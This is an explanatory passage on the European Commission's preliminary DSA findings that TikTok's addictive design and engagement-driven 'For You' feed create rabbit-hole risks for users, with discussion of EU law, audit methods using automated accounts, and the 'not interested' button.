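The findings of 6 February cover infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the app keeps rewarding users with new content, which can put them into "autopilot mode" and weaken their self-control. The Commission says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

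The Commission considers TikTok's existing screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and doubts its parental controls because parents need time and skill to set them up. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, adapt its recommender, and add effective breaks, including at night. A message meant to send people to bed can keep them watching, as the Chinese platform's sleep reminder showed, so TikTok would have to test whether any new breaks work.

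TikTok called these findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports.

### How watching becomes a sign of interest

The November findings are about how TikTok interprets what its users do. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), says that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, for example, the system treats this as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more of them.

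Suppose a teenager who has begun to worry about her weight watches a video called "what I eat in a day" to the end. She may have enjoyed it, compared herself with the presenter and felt worse, or hoped for advice on how to stop worrying. TikTok logs the same watch time in each case. The feed then offers her another such video, and if she watches that too, the log contains more evidence that she likes them.

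*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists they had deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, which one official called the "least harmful" category. They are concerned about repetition, since a person may receive hundreds or even thousands of videos on the same theme. According to *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), a Commission spokesman said the effects include stress, sadness, anxiety, low self-esteem, dissatisfaction with one's body, and the worsening of eating disorders and other existing conditions.

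In the cooking clips example, better matching was the harmless explanation for a rising click rate, but here it could cause the harm. Someone with an eating disorder may have had a strong interest in diet videos long before she opened TikTok, and a recommender that detects this accurately will show her more of them. The Commission therefore needs to consider whether showing her these videos makes her ill, but it doesn't need to establish whether the feed created her interest in them.

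The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience", according to *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

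TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to Stokel-Walker, TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion. Ströbele Romero notes that past fines were far lower and that the Commission says it wants a solution rather than a penalty. In December 2025, the Commission settled an earlier case about TikTok's advertising by accepting binding commitments. It has no fixed deadline for a decision, and the European Commission (2026) still described the breach as preliminary in a post on 30 November 2026.

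### What TikTok's risk report measured

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the risk assessment that TikTok published for 2025. In the assessment, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see. It also acknowledges that repeatedly viewing videos on one theme, which it calls "Concentrated Content", may harm people's well-being even if every video follows the rules.

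The difficulty is that TikTok gave one set of ratings to a broad category that combined Concentrated Content with other risks, such as excessive use and dangerous challenges. It judged the severity "Medium-High" and the probability "Likely", and lowered the overall risk from "Medium-High" to "Medium" to allow for its safeguards. Isola found little information about what people see after a first video on a sensitive theme, such as how often similar videos follow, whether they become more extreme, or whether the sequence keeps people watching.

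TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which uses models to avoid showing many similar videos in a row. The report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates. Its evidence for the lower rating includes the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rules, so, as Isola points out, removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

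Suppose TikTok removes 95% of the videos that break its rules on self-harm. A user whose feed contains 40 permitted videos about loneliness every evening will still see all 40. To find out whether dispersion helps her, TikTok would have to compare how many of these videos she sees with and without it.

TikTok seems to have had a way to make that comparison. According to an internal review that Martin describes and Bloomberg first reported, the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

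Nobody can know from his case what the changes would have done for him, but TikTok could have measured how much they reduced repetition across the whole group. A control group is the best way to find out whether a safeguard works, but a tenth of TikTok's users is millions of people, far more than it would need to detect a change in what the feed recommends. Detecting a change in rare harms would take much larger groups. That is a reason to run a big experiment, but those harms were also a risk to the people in it. A company that expects a safeguard to protect children needs a strong reason to withhold it from so many of them.

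### Which rules require intent, deception or harm

The November case rests on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess serious risks from the design and use of their services, including foreseeable harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and to consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. The Commission has to show a real risk, but it doesn't have to prove that TikTok intended any harm or misled anyone, or that the feed made a particular person ill.

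Three other European rules could apply to a feed, and they set different tests.

| Rule | Is intent necessary? | Is deception necessary? | Is harm necessary? | Would it reach a feed that only follows its measurements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, duties to assess and reduce risks | No | No | A serious risk is enough | Yes |
| DSA, ban on deceptive interfaces | No | No, distorting users' choices is enough | No | Perhaps |
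| DSA, option without profiling | No | No | No | Yes, but only by requiring an alternative |
| AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | Partly | No, subliminal or manipulative techniques also count | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Probably not in most cases |

Article 25 of the DSA bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its usual targets are "dark patterns", such as making a subscription harder to cancel than to start. The law's introductory text covers designs that distort choices "on purpose or in effect", so a design that won an A/B test could break the rule even if no one understood why it won. It is less clear whether the order of videos counts as part of an interface. The DSA also doesn't define "manipulate", so it doesn't settle Klenk's disagreements with Susser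 and colleagues.

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests. The requirement applies even if no one has shown that the ordinary feed is harmful. TikTok announced in 2023 that users in Europe who turned personalisation off would get videos popular where they live and around the world. Those videos aren't chosen using guesses about the individual user, but the recommender still influences the selection, since a video may have become popular because the personalised feed showed it to millions of other people. Personalisation is on by default, so people who never look for the option don't benefit from it.

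The AI Act is a separate EU law, and its ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. Someone must supply or use an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

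Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers added the word "effect" during the negotiations, so a company can break the Act's ban on manipulation without intending to change behaviour. But the technique must still be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully" manipulative. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines count a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence behaviour or objectively aims to do so. Incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban under certain conditions.

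Suppose TikTok's engineers train a model to predict viewing time, and it ends up sending lonely people videos about loneliness. The engineers deliberately ranked videos by viewing time to keep people watching, but nobody chose to target loneliness, so TikTok could argue that this part of the result was incidental. A regulator would also need to show that users took decisions they would not otherwise have taken, which again requires a counterfactual. The AI Act applies much more clearly to an app that plays unsettling sounds to make people buy something than to TikTok's feed.

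The Commission has proposed two laws that would narrow these gaps. The Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would ban interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the wording comes from Article 25 of the DSA, but that article applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that existing consumer and data protection laws cover. The new ban would apply to any trader with an online interface. The Act would also let the Commission add to a list of banned designs without a new law.

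The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Regulators would not have to prove a risk on each platform separately. But the word "solely" could make the rule easy to evade, since a company might add one survey answer to a formula with fifty engagement signals. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to agree on either law.

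### What an automated account can show

The Commission has published little about how it tested the feed. Martin reports that officials obtained internal documents and data, and that psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers helped them examine some 20,000 videos. The officials said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm, and that they keep their testing methods secret so platforms can't game them. TikTok can inspect the file, but outsiders can't yet judge how well the tests imitated real users.

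Researchers and journalists often test feeds with automated accounts (sock puppets). A program opens an account, watches every video on a chosen subject to the end, skips the rest and records what the feed offers next. For *Inside TikTok's Algorithm* (2021), The Wall Street Journal ran more than a hundred such accounts. One lingered on sad videos, and after about 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos it received were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a program.

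A similar dispute about YouTube produced two sets of results that seemed to conflict. Automated accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations reached increasingly extreme videos, but records of real people's browsing suggested that people mostly reached such videos by other means, such as links on other websites.

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) explain how both can be true. They simulated users who value different items differently and a recommender that learns from what similar users choose. A program that blindly followed the recommendations ended up with niche content. Simulated users who chose for themselves rarely picked that content, because most of them got little out of it. The recommender learned from their choices, so it could end up showing that content less often.

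An invented example shows how much the result depends on the viewer. Suppose 5% of TikTok's videos are sad, and the feed follows this rule:

share of sad videos tomorrow = 5% + 90% × share of sad videos among those watched today

An automated account that watches only sad videos soon gets a feed that is 95% sad videos. For real people, the share of sad videos settles at a level that depends on how likely they are to watch one when it appears.

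| Viewer | Sad videos in the feed after it settles |
|---|---|
| Automated account that watches only sad videos | 95% |
| Person twice as likely to watch a sad video as any other | 91% |
| Person equally likely to watch either | 50% |
| Person half as likely to watch a sad video | 9% |

The algorithm is the same in every row. An auditor who reported only the first figure would badly mislead someone in the last row. An analyst with browsing records might make the opposite mistake and overlook a small group whose feeds contain 91% sad videos, because the average will still be about 9% if nearly everyone else belongs in the last row. The DSA requires TikTok to consider that group, and the automated account's result is roughly correct for its members.

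Ribeiro and colleagues' explanation also fits TikTok less well than YouTube. Their simulated users pick from what the system offers, but on TikTok the next video starts by itself. A user has to act to refuse it, and by then the app may have recorded several seconds of viewing. The explanation also assumes that people seldom choose content of little value to them, whereas the Commission is worried about people who keep watching videos that make them feel worse.

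Viewing histories from real users would help establish how many people are in each row. Europeans can ask TikTok for their own histories and pass them to researchers. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and a history doesn't show how a video made someone feel. Other data are harder to get. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok wasn't giving researchers adequate access to public data.

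### What a "not interested" button measures

TikTok users can press a "not interested" button to ask for fewer videos like the one on the screen. The Commission says this "may not be enough to change the content feed", because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over such requests. Officials added that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

TikTok hasn't published a formula that would confirm this, but a simple one could produce the same pattern. Suppose the app scores each video by how many seconds it expects her to watch, which gives diet videos 30 and travel videos 12. When she presses the button on a diet video, the app subtracts 20 points from similar ones, so they score 10 and fall below travel. If the penalty halves every week, diet videos will score 20 a week later and rank above travel again, and the button will seem to her to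 have stopped working.

Explicit and implicit feedback conflict here, as they did for Ekstrand and Willemsen's viewer of game shows. TikTok might argue that the user's viewing is the better guide to what she likes. That argument is less convincing when she has pressed a button to stop a specific kind of video, because her request is about videos she has already seen. If she keeps watching them anyway, she may have the problem the Commission describes.

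Overriding the button also spoils the data it collects. Suppose 1,000 people press it in the first week and only 100 of them press it in the fourth. The other 900 may be happy with their new feeds, may have learned that pressing it is useless, or may have left the app. TikTok would see the same fall in each case. Low use among everyone else is just as hard to interpret, since many may not know the button exists. Isola criticises TikTok's report for measuring its user tools by how many people adopt them instead of by what they change. If the seconds a user spends finding the button count as viewing time, they could even add to the evidence that she likes the video.

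This is probably the easiest of the Commission's claims for an outsider to check, and automated accounts are well suited to testing it. An auditor could run two accounts that watch the same videos for the same number of seconds, and have only one press "not interested" on diet videos. If the next 200 videos include 60 diet videos for the account that never pressed the button and 50 for the one that did, the button removed about a sixth of them. The auditor would need many pairs, because two identical accounts may receive different feeds by chance. But the test doesn't require the accounts to behave like typical people, so TikTok's objection to The Wall Street Journal's experiment would be much weaker here.

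If a company knew that the button did little and kept the label anyway, users would have a false belief about what controls their feeds. That would be close to what Susser and colleagues call hidden influence, and might also break the DSA's ban on deceptive interfaces. The Commission has instead treated the button as an ineffective safeguard, so it does not have to show what TikTok knew or what users believed.

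It is harder to predict what would happen if TikTok stopped using viewing time. Many people watch without ever liking or following anything, so the company would know much less about them, and the feed might depend more on the tastes of people who do. Likes can also be "positive signs of interest" in sad videos, and some users harmed by diet videos would still explicitly ask for them. When Milli and colleagues ranked Twitter posts by what people said they wanted, the posts were less angry, but fewer came from the other political side. Dropping viewing time could still help users who want to stop seeing a theme and can't.

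Controls also leave users to limit the feed themselves. The Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let people turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still gives users too much of the responsibility. The people most absorbed in a feed are probably the least likely to open its settings.

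### Acting on effects without proving manipulation

Under Article 34 of the DSA, failing to study what a feed does to its users is itself a breach. If the law instead required proof of manipulation, companies could benefit from not looking for it, as they do under a strict reading of Susser and colleagues' definition. TikTok can investigate far more easily than a regulator can, because it has the records, the control groups and the ability to change the feed. Article 34 also covers software that has learned something harmful from its measurements without anyone's knowledge, the situation that Carroll and colleagues thought justified precautions.

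The main weakness of this approach is that it can't separate cause from effect. Sad people may watch more sad videos, and sad videos may also make people sadder. Either would result in unhappy people watching feeds full of sad videos. Psychiatrists who examine 20,000 videos can judge which ones look risky when watched in large numbers, but they can't tell from the videos how viewers would have felt with a different feed.

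Uncertainty about whether long runs of such videos make people ill is a good reason for TikTok to investigate, and its report contains little sign that it has. The Commission's charge of inadequate assessment therefore looks strong on the public evidence. The uncertainty matters more for the charge of inadequate safeguards, because the Commission has to show that the safeguards don't reduce the risk enough. It has not published the figures that would let outsiders check this.

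"Enough" is also undefined. Isola complains that TikTok doesn't specify how many similar videos in a row it allows, but the Commission hasn't publicly named a number either. Five videos about loneliness in an evening may be harmless to most people but too many for a few. A company facing a possible fine of billions of dollars can reasonably ask what would count as compliance. The Commission would probably answer that a fixed limit would be easy to game and that TikTok knows its users better than any regulator does. Leaving the limit undefined gives the company flexibility but also gives the Commission a great deal of discretion.

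Some critics of such rules worry about lawful speech. Videos about grief or eating disorders can comfort people and help them recover, and dispersion might break up a stream that someone values. Dispersion also requires somebody to decide which subjects are dangerous when repeated. Officials stress that they aren't asking TikTok to remove anything. Their proposal to stop using viewing time would avoid the need for a list of sensitive subjects, because it would treat videos about loneliness and videos about football the same way. But it would also make the feed worse at finding football for people who like it.

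If TikTok agrees to change the feed, someone will have to check whether the change works. The most reliable method would be to introduce it for a random half of users first, then compare how many videos on the same theme each half receives and ask both halves how they feel. That would withhold a safeguard from some people, as TikTok did with its 10% control group. A smaller comparison, a few weeks long and limited to consenting adults, would expose fewer people to the risk but reveal little about the teenagers the Commission most wants to protect.
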